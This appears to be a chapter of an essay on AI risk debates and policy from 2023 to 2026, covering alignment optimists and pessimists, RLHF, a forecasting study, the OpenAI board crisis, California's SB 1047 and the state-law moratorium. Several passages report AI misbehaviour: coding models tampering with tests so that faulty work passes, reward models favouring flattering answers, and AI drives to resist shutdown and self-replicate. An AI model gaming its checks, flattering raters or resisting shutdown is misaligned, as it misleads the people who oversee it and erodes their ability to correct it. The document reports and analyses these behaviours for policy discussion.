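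Soares called this a common confusion. Everyone agrees that a clever AI will be able to work out what people want, but he saw no reason why it would care. Pope again said that Soares had missed the point, which was about the order in which a model learns things and how easily it can use them to make decisions. He argued that if human values are among the easiest things for a network to base its decisions on, an AI will be aligned before it can destroy civilisation.

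The values reach the model's behaviour mostly through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a separate model to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts the raters' choices, usually by this formula:

*P*(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The formula covers only whether a rater would pick an answer, not whether the answer is true or good for anyone. So a flattering answer, or one with a mistake too subtle for the rater to catch, can earn a high score. The moratorium campaigner made this point when he wrote that such training produces systems whose outputs get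 graders to click "thumbs-up".

Belrose had already answered a version of this objection, that training only teaches an AI to play a nicer character. Belrose wrote that to "internalize" a goal is to keep pursuing it in new situations. Whether an AI has internalized a goal is then a question of generalisation, the same ability that lets a network recognise a cat it has never seen, and researchers know a fair amount about how networks generalise.

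Soares thinks they will generalise badly just when it matters. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they invented birth control and ice cream. They knew where children came from, but what they cared about had matched evolution's "goal" only in the surroundings where they evolved. He wrote that being reassured by today's models behaving well is like breeding squirrels that reproduce nicely and concluding that cleverer squirrels would never invent birth control. Pope considers all such comparisons worthless. Evolution and gradient descent work differently, and in his view the differences explain the results, so what happened to people is no guide to what will happen to networks.

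The comparison shows that a selection process can produce a mind that wants something other than what the process selected for, but it doesn't show how often gradient descent does this.

Ordinary use of the models provides more direct evidence. Developers have repeatedly caught coding models tampering with the tests meant to check their work, so that faulty programs appear to pass. The same models can explain why this is dishonest. Soares would call this the gap between knowing and caring, though training may simply have rewarded the models too strongly for finishing tasks. Either way, their grasp of human values didn't reliably govern what they did.

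### From easy alignment to a risk of 1%

Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, and thought this could go on indefinitely. They didn't claim that people could supervise a superintelligence directly. The moratorium campaigner objects that success with systems less clever than people provides little evidence about systems cleverer than people, and that judging a superhuman plan may take superhuman ability. A weaker model might find nothing wrong with a disastrous plan and approve it.

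The chain also has to be very reliable to justify the number. If there were ten handovers from one generation to the next, and a failure at any of them were fatal, each could have no more than about a 0.1% chance of failure to keep the total risk under 1%. The requirement is looser if people can catch a failure and go back, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they could. The campaigner puts the chance that everyone will die at about 80%, and at more than 98% if AGI arrives before 2040.

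Byrnes said he would be pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because somebody might not use it. A general who wants to win a war, or a founder who wants to get rich, may decide that the best tool is an AI that wants the same thing very badly. Others will think it wrong to build minds that only serve, or trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or be curious to see what happens. A few would like machines to replace people. Byrnes expected the world to contain both well-supervised AIs and ruthless ones, with the outcome depending on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about all this, but not that someone who had thought carefully could put the risk at 1%.

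That last remark goes too far, since someone who expected well-behaved AIs to be far more numerous and better equipped might honestly arrive at a low figure. But he is right that Belrose and Pope's essay is almost entirely about the technical question. Even if all its arguments are correct, their 1% estimate also needs an argument about what people will do with AI, and they barely give one.

### Will future AI learn in the same way?

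Byrnes's other main objection was that the evidence came from language models, while he expects the most powerful AI to learn more like a brain. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, but a person's brain changes slightly during ten minutes of thinking about a hard problem, and the changes from the first five minutes help with the next five. Belrose and Pope had pointed out that developers can reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Byrnes replied that if a machine never stops learning, the results are open to question as soon as it takes in anything new, even the morning newspaper. He asked Belrose and Pope to state plainly that their essay wouldn't apply to such a system, because people building other kinds of AI were treating it as reassurance.

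Belrose refused. She replied that the argument covers any AI that its developers can adjust directly by something like gradient descent, and that they could let a system keep learning during the experiments and watch what happened. Byrnes admitted that if future AI did resemble the language models of 2023, he found much of both the optimists' case and the pessimists' case plausible.

Neither side has clearly won. The leading systems of 2026 still begin by learning to predict human text, as Belrose and Pope expected, but developers now also train them heavily by trial and error on long tasks. This later training depends less on imitating people and more on getting results.

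### What still favours the optimists

Pessimists used to argue that developers would have to state precisely what an AI should want before they could build a safe one, and the moratorium campaigner was still saying so in 2023. Developers have since built models that understand vague requests and usually act on them sensibly, without anyone having written human values down in mathematics. Most failures in ordinary use, such as the tampering with tests, look more like an employee cutting corners than an enemy waiting for a chance to attack.

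A pessimist will say that things would look like this before an AI was strong enough to rebel. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, objects to this argument. It says that the two predict AIs trained by present methods will have alien preferences and kill everyone, but offer no theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of the book's confidence. Still, a danger that appears only above some level of capability would be hard to test for below it, and the optimists' claim that good behaviour will last is hard to test for the same reason.

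Opinion among researchers seems to have turned against the optimists during 2026. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from that year, says researchers had sounded hopeful until a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, "broke the vibes". Its author had favoured a pause but became more wary of one after talking to a researcher.

### Two attempts to find the source of the disagreement

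In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried to get the two sides to talk. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), describes the attempt, and the journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were AI experts.

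For eight weeks the sceptics and the worriers read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
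| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Eight weeks of argument barely changed anyone's views, and many of those who did change their views gave other reasons. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. Both groups expected very capable AI, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to displace people and that killing every human being would remain hard. They were also more confident in society's ability to respond.

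The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who distrusted long chains of theory, said a real demonstration would worry them more, and the worried group would relax somewhat if none came. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' median members. Arguments about AI's near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, mattered even less.

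One reader suggested that the worriers relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past. Another replied that this was probably true, but that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction is probably not strong enough. The worriers thought it was survival that required many things to go right. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how opinion divides among experts in general. The superforecasters had also earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years.

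Field's survey of 111 experts, described earlier, covered more people in less depth. It asked them to rate nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 interviews. On some statements the professions hardly differed. The claim that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control averaged 3.71 out of 5 among safety researchers, 3.35 among academics and 3.36 among people in industry. They differed more on the claim that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, which averaged 1.29 among safety researchers, 2.93 among academics and 2.71 among people in industry. Many of the less worried therefore seem to accept that an AI may resist, but expect people to overcome it.

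Field also found that 63% of the experts knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. To someone who has never met the idea, an off switch looks like a complete answer to the danger, and a better explanation might well change that person's mind. It wouldn't have persuaded the superforecasters, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, or Belrose and Pope, who knew AI safety theory thoroughly and rejected it.

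## November 2023 to November 2024: the OpenAI board crisis and California's SB 1047

OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in charge of the business, with a charter stating that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. When it tried to do so in November 2023, the directors found that they could not control the company.

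- **17 November:** Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.
- **19 November:** After a weekend of talks about Altman's return, the board appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman.
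- **20 November:** More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed the threat too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **21 November:** OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

### Was it effective altruists against accelerationists?

Accelerationists immediately blamed Altman's dismissal on doomers. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds quotes a young AI entrepreneur who called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Verdon predicted that nobody would ever trust doomers again. The accusation had some basis, since Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity, and Sutskever was leading a team working on aligning superintelligence.

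People closer to the decision gave a different account. Shear said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety, and he had no obvious motive to hide one, since he had himself called for slower AI development. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little role and that the directors feared Altman was gathering power and escaping oversight.

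OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the board had fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

In a podcast interview that May, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account fits Sutskever's sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

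None of these witnesses is neutral. The directors had a failed dismissal to justify, and OpenAI chose what to publish from an investigation it had paid for. But the two sides had opposite interests, and neither described a fight over how fast to build AI. D'Angelo, who had no known ties to effective altruism, also voted for the dismissal. Safety mattered indirectly, because directors who are supposed to stop a dangerous project need truthful information about it.

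The affair hurt the safety camp whether a few effective altruists had nearly destroyed a leading company out of fear, as accelerationists claimed, or the directors had serious grounds for acting, as they maintained, but barely explained their reasons while the staff turned against them. People sympathetic to AI safety lost their seats on the only board that could dismiss the head of the best-known laboratory. Truthdig reported a fear among effective altruists that the episode might damage their reputation as much as FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of their donor Sam Bankman-Fried. A jury had convicted him of fraud two weeks before the board acted.

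### Two lobbies in Washington

That autumn, reporters also examined who paid for Washington's advice on AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, chose and trained the fellows. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, signed on 30 October, required companies to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ computer operations to train.

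Critics thought Horizon's fellows were steering Congress to focus on extinction risk and to adopt licences that would suit the leading laboratories. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to think and that Open Philanthropy had no say in where they worked. Still, a funder can influence Congress without giving orders if it can pick fellows who already share its priorities. Congress has few technical experts and has borrowed them from outside for decades. Politico also found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

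Andreessen Horowitz was meanwhile building a rival operation. In December 2023 its co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would support any candidate of either party who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to choke off important technologies. In July 2024 he and Andreessen argued in "The Little Tech Agenda" that startups need friendly government because they can't afford the lobbyists and lawyers that big companies have. Although the campaign was named for small companies, the investors behind it managed tens of billions of dollars and wanted much the same as Meta on open-source AI.

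By August 2024, Arnold and Toner judged that the technology companies and their lobbyists had "arguably pulled ahead" in Washington. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills but passed almost none that would restrain companies. The first full test of the two sides came in California.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate power. The bill's supporters drew on doubts that AI companies could govern themselves, which the OpenAI crisis had strengthened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a letter from AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, who did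 not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough.

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. According to the committee, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computation, so the bill targeted the next generation.

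A developer of such a model would have had these main duties:

- Before training, it had to write a safety plan, publish it with any secrets removed, guard the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its own control.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep the model back if the risk was unreasonable.
- Afterwards, it had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and leave employees free to report dangers.

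"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale caused by an AI acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious crime. The bill exempted harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

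The liability rule was "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. A company that did less than its rivals would have been easier to sue. The attorney general could have sought damages, court orders, and a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

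Wiener heavily amended the bill in August 2024, after objections from companies, academics and open-source programmers. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors.

| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
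| Civil penalties | Possible without harm or an imminent threat | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Yearly statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No special criminal penalty |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Safety plan | Sent to the regulator | Published, with redactions |
| Prices | Uniform public price list | No such rule |

Not all of these changes weakened the bill, since audits would start two years earlier and the public would see the safety plans. The perjury clause punished lying to the state, not building a model that turned out to be dangerous, but it had helped the bill's opponents, some of whom told startup founders that they might go to prison.

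### A startup fine-tunes an open model

Many opponents were worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on new data. Suppose a startup downloads an open model that the bill covers and spends $5 million on fine-tuning it for hospitals. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ of them, so the startup uses

5,000,000 × 10¹⁸ = 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

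Before August, the bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations as the developer of a new one. That much computing would cost $30 million at this price, so the startup would have no developer's duties and the original company would stay responsible. But from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have changed the threshold. If it had lowered it to 3 × 10²⁴, the startup would have needed its own safety plan, audits and sworn certificate. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would have had the same effect, because the startup's $5 million would then buy 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

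After the August amendment, nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning counted as a developer, and no agency could lower that threshold. A company that spent $40 million would have counted as a developer under either version of the bill. The amendment therefore protected small firms more from future regulators and falling computing prices than from anything they faced in 2024.

It helped the original model's developer less. The Assembly committee had already noticed the problem in June. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while OpenAI reported that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. Since that is 65 million times less text, the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of everything others might make from its model. The August version required developers to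 take care rather than provide assurance of safety. It held a developer responsible only if its model had materially enabled the harm, though Meta still couldn't recall a model once people had downloaded it.

The final definition of a "covered model derivative" may also have left a gap. Read literally, it excludes copies that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, so a court might have had to decide who was responsible for the startup's version.

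### Who supported it and who opposed it

In their *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it required no licence. Former OpenAI employees supported it too. So did Elon Musk, whose own AI company would probably have had to comply, though he called it a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024). He said he had long wanted governments to regulate AI like any other technology that might endanger the public.

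The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers, urged Newsom to sign the bill. More than 120 actors, directors and other entertainers also wrote to him, arguing that it would protect everybody, not just artists. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* quotes a Republican supporter in the Assembly, Devon Mathis, who was thinking of power grids and water systems.

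Anthropic (2024) gave the amended bill qualified support in a letter to the governor on 21 August, saying that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, liked the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans. He thought serious misuse might become possible within one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act before then. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. In an earlier letter, Anthropic had asked the state to rely on deterrence and give up most enforcement before harm occurred, and Wiener had met that request about halfway.

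OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks as a matter of national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a company. Altman had asked the US Senate in 2023 for a federal licensing agency, a stronger measure than anything in SB 1047, but Congress had not created one.

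Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. Google, Meta, Y Combinator and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. Their shared argument, according to CalMatters (2024), was that compliance costs would hurt startups and fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing open models. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported. Li wrote in *Fortune* that it would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech". Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, but academics at seven University of California campuses also objected, according to CalChamber (2024).

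Leading California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic reported in *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), and eight House members, including Ro Khanna, wrote to the governor against it. Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made the most detailed case, arguing that nobody yet had reliable tests for the dangers and that controlling physical materials would do more to stop biological or nuclear weapons. They also objected that the bill put speculative misuse ahead of real harms such as scams and fake pornography, and cited testimony by Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots". They were using the AI ethicists' complaint, that speculative risks distract from present harms, as a reason to reject a safety law. They did support the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

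They also feared that the few companies subject to the law would capture its regulator. Andreessen had predicted in 2023 that big AI companies would seek such rules to form a cartel. But Google, Meta and OpenAI joined his firm in opposing the bill, even though it exempted nearly everyone else. Anthropic's behavior fits his prediction better, but only partly, because it had asked for a weaker bill than Wiener's.

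### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill 32–1. The Assembly passed it 49–15 on 28 August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office. The Senate's final vote the next day was 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Kris Yotam's wiki lists these two votes as 48–16 and 30–9, probably because California legislators can add or change votes after the count.

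Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size instead of their risks. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, he wrote, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the state should not regulate such dangers.

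Newsom's point about small models has some merit. State officials could have updated the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and said the final training run cost under $6 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill in his newsletter thezvi, found Newsom's reasoning perverse, because Newsom faulted the bill for covering too little while siding with people who thought it covered too much. Mowshowitz also argued that the state has to make developers build a system safely, since it can't easily enforce limits on what people do with it later.

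### Why it failed

Newsom's concern about size was probably not decisive. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower successor that also selects developers by computing power and revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law leaves out most of what companies had fought, including compulsory audits and the new duty of care.

Economic worries probably counted for more. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference that the bill might damage California's competitiveness and have a chilling effect on open-source developers. He didn't mention open source in his message to the Senate, but he noted near the start that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Opposition from Pelosi and her colleagues in Congress also made a veto safer for a Democratic governor widely thought to want the presidency. Nobody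 outside his office can say how much he was persuaded and how much he was pressured, since the industry and the members of Congress were making the same arguments.

Amodei thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had underrated the burden of unnecessary rules "until very late in the process". That may explain some of the academics' hostility, but earlier amendments would hardly have satisfied business. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent after the August changes, that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

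Some opponents presented SB 1047 as an effective altruist project and attacked Dan Hendrycks for his stake in a startup that tested AI for safety, which he gave up in July. The damage from the OpenAI affair may have made such attacks easier, but large majorities of legislators still voted for the bill. It is unclear from the polls what the public wanted. Supporters' polls found big majorities in favour, while the Chamber's, which used different wording, found more voters against than for.

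The legislature passed SB 1047, which the safety camp supported, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. The Senate had the votes, but the Assembly was at least five short of the 54 it needed, and the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

### The tech right backs Trump

Andreessen had endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016. On 16 July 2024 he and Horowitz announced on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump. They objected to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, to its executive order on AI, and to a proposed tax on gains in the value of unsold shares, which Andreessen called the final straw.

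Other investors had already backed Trump. David Sacks co-hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June, and Musk endorsed him on 13 July, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally. Two days later Trump chose J.D. Vance, a former venture capitalist, as his running mate. Vance had just told a Senate hearing that he suspected the big companies were warning about AI safety to entrench themselves, much as Andreessen had argued. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

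Silicon Valley was split over the election. Reid Hoffman, Vinod Khosla and hundreds of other investors backed Kamala Harris, and in October even Horowitz said he would donate to groups supporting her. Views on the danger of AI did not follow party lines. The Democrats Pelosi and Khanna had opposed SB 1047, while Musk, who had supported it, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans. Trump won on 5 November with the backing of both Musk, who put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10–20%, and Andreessen, who dismissed the danger.

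## January 2025 to summer 2026: accelerationists in government and the fight over state laws

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy.

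The repeal of Biden's order removed less than either side suggested. The order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about them and share their safety test results, but it gave officials no power to block a release.

Vice President Vance explained the new approach to other governments on 11 February at a summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain had begun in 2023 to discuss AI safety. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Much of the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), echoed Andreessen. Vance warned that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. He also promised a level playing field for "little tech", a16z's phrase. Vance said he did not mean that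 all concerns about safety "go out the window", a caveat that most reports skipped but Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

The government adopted a16z's economics but ignored Verdon's philosophy. Vance's speech contained much less of e/acc. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and promised American workers a seat at the table. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical post about e/acc's physics, quotes the founders' aim of hastening the "technocapital singularity". Trump's order instead lists its aims as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

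### What accelerationists asked for and what they got

In December 2024 Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as White House "AI and crypto czar" (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024). Sacks helped lead work on the new plan, which Trump launched on 23 July 2025. Fortune (2025) called the day a "victory lap" for the accelerationists.

Andreessen's 2023 list of policy requests, as summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, was to let companies build as fast as they could, keep big firms from capturing the regulators, and let open-source AI spread freely. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) added nuclear power and more high-skilled immigration. Their firm then sent the White House a detailed submission, outlined in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). The table compares these requests with the U.S. federal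 government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Response in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development | Agencies should find and remove rules that hinder AI, and review past consumer-protection cases against AI companies |
| Let the federal government lead, not the states | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, but not interfere with "prudent" laws |
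| Support open-source models | Government should create a "supportive environment"; developers decide what to release |
| Give startups access to computing power | A financial market for computing time, and a shared national research resource |
| Build more nuclear power | Faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres, support for fission and fusion |
| Confirm that developers may train on copyrighted work | Nothing |
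| Admit more skilled immigrants | Nothing; training for American workers instead |

In his speech that day, Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learned from, but the speech did not change copyright law. The omission of immigration is easier to explain, because Trump's nationalist supporters had been fighting the tech right over visas since the previous Christmas. That September, he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main skilled-worker visa.

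The plan also contains much that Andreessen had not asked for and that a safety researcher could have written. The White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and called for research into interpreting and controlling them, although Andreessen's manifesto had scorned such worries. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the tests depended on the companies' cooperation. Laboratories with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

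Under another addition, federal agencies would buy language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias". Officials would then have to decide what counts as bias, which fits badly with a distrust of central power.

Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, sums up the plan as "speed first, safeguards later". That fairly describes what the plan required of AI companies, which was almost nothing, but not the research it proposed. Support for some of its stricter promises also faded. The plan called for tougher enforcement of chip export controls, but Sacks argued for loosening them, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before.

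### The ten-year moratorium

The plan's wording on the states was mild because Congress had just rejected something much stronger. In May 2025 House Republicans had put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that Trump called "big" and "beautiful". It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to use, and general laws that treated AI like anything else. A state could still have sued a company whose chatbot defrauded people, but it could not have enforced a law requiring companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a helpline, because such a law applies only to AI.

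The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would not have put federal rules in their place. Critics call this "empty" preemption. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules, that AI crosses state lines, and that Congress needed time to write a national standard. Opponents replied that Congress had failed for years to regulate social media, and that the ban would take away its main reason to act on AI.

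The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but each provision has to be mainly about federal money, and a plain ban on state AI laws would not qualify. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on funding. States that wanted a share of a $42 billion programme to extend broadband would have to refrain from regulating AI.

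After the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on what a budget bill may contain, questioned the text, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million of new money. The change greatly weakened the incentive. Split equally, $42 billion is about $840 million per state, while $500 million is $10 million per state, which California could easily give up. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the new wording still put the whole $42 billion at risk. If she was right, rural states with poor internet connections had the most to lose, and many of those have Republican governors.

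The opponents had separate reasons:

- Governors and state attorneys general were defending their own powers. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress against it.
- Child-safety groups and bereaved parents wanted state laws on chatbots and fake sexual images.
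- Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against copying a performer's voice.
- Populist Republicans saw a gift to companies they disliked. According to Tran, Bannon helped to mobilise opposition on those grounds. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it, and said she would vote against the bill if it came back unchanged.
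- Safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate the most powerful models. Dario Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency rule.

The safety groups could not have won this alone, because few Republican senators were worried about rogue superintelligence. But all of them had to answer to parents and to a governor. The child-safety campaigners gave the coalition a cause that senators found hard to vote against, and the governors made it safe for Republicans to defy the White House.

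Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, belonged to several of these groups. She had worked for years on a children's online safety bill, represented Nashville's musicians and was preparing to run for governor. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and people's names, voices and likenesses.

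To qualify for the exemptions, a state law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups and Cantwell objected that almost any enforceable rule burdens somebody, so companies could challenge the laws that the compromise claimed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next evening, saying that the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed the protection. She joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. It passed 99–1 early on 1 July, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

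The 99–1 vote exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he knew he had lost, and so did others who would have voted for it a day earlier. Tran calls the moratorium's "near passing" alarming, which seems closer to the truth. With 53 Republicans in the Senate and Vance to break a tie, its supporters could lose only three Republican votes.

### From an executive order to a "framework"

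Three weeks later, the Action Plan included a clause on funding that alluded to what Cruz had tried, according to Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025). In November Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Many of the same people objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December.

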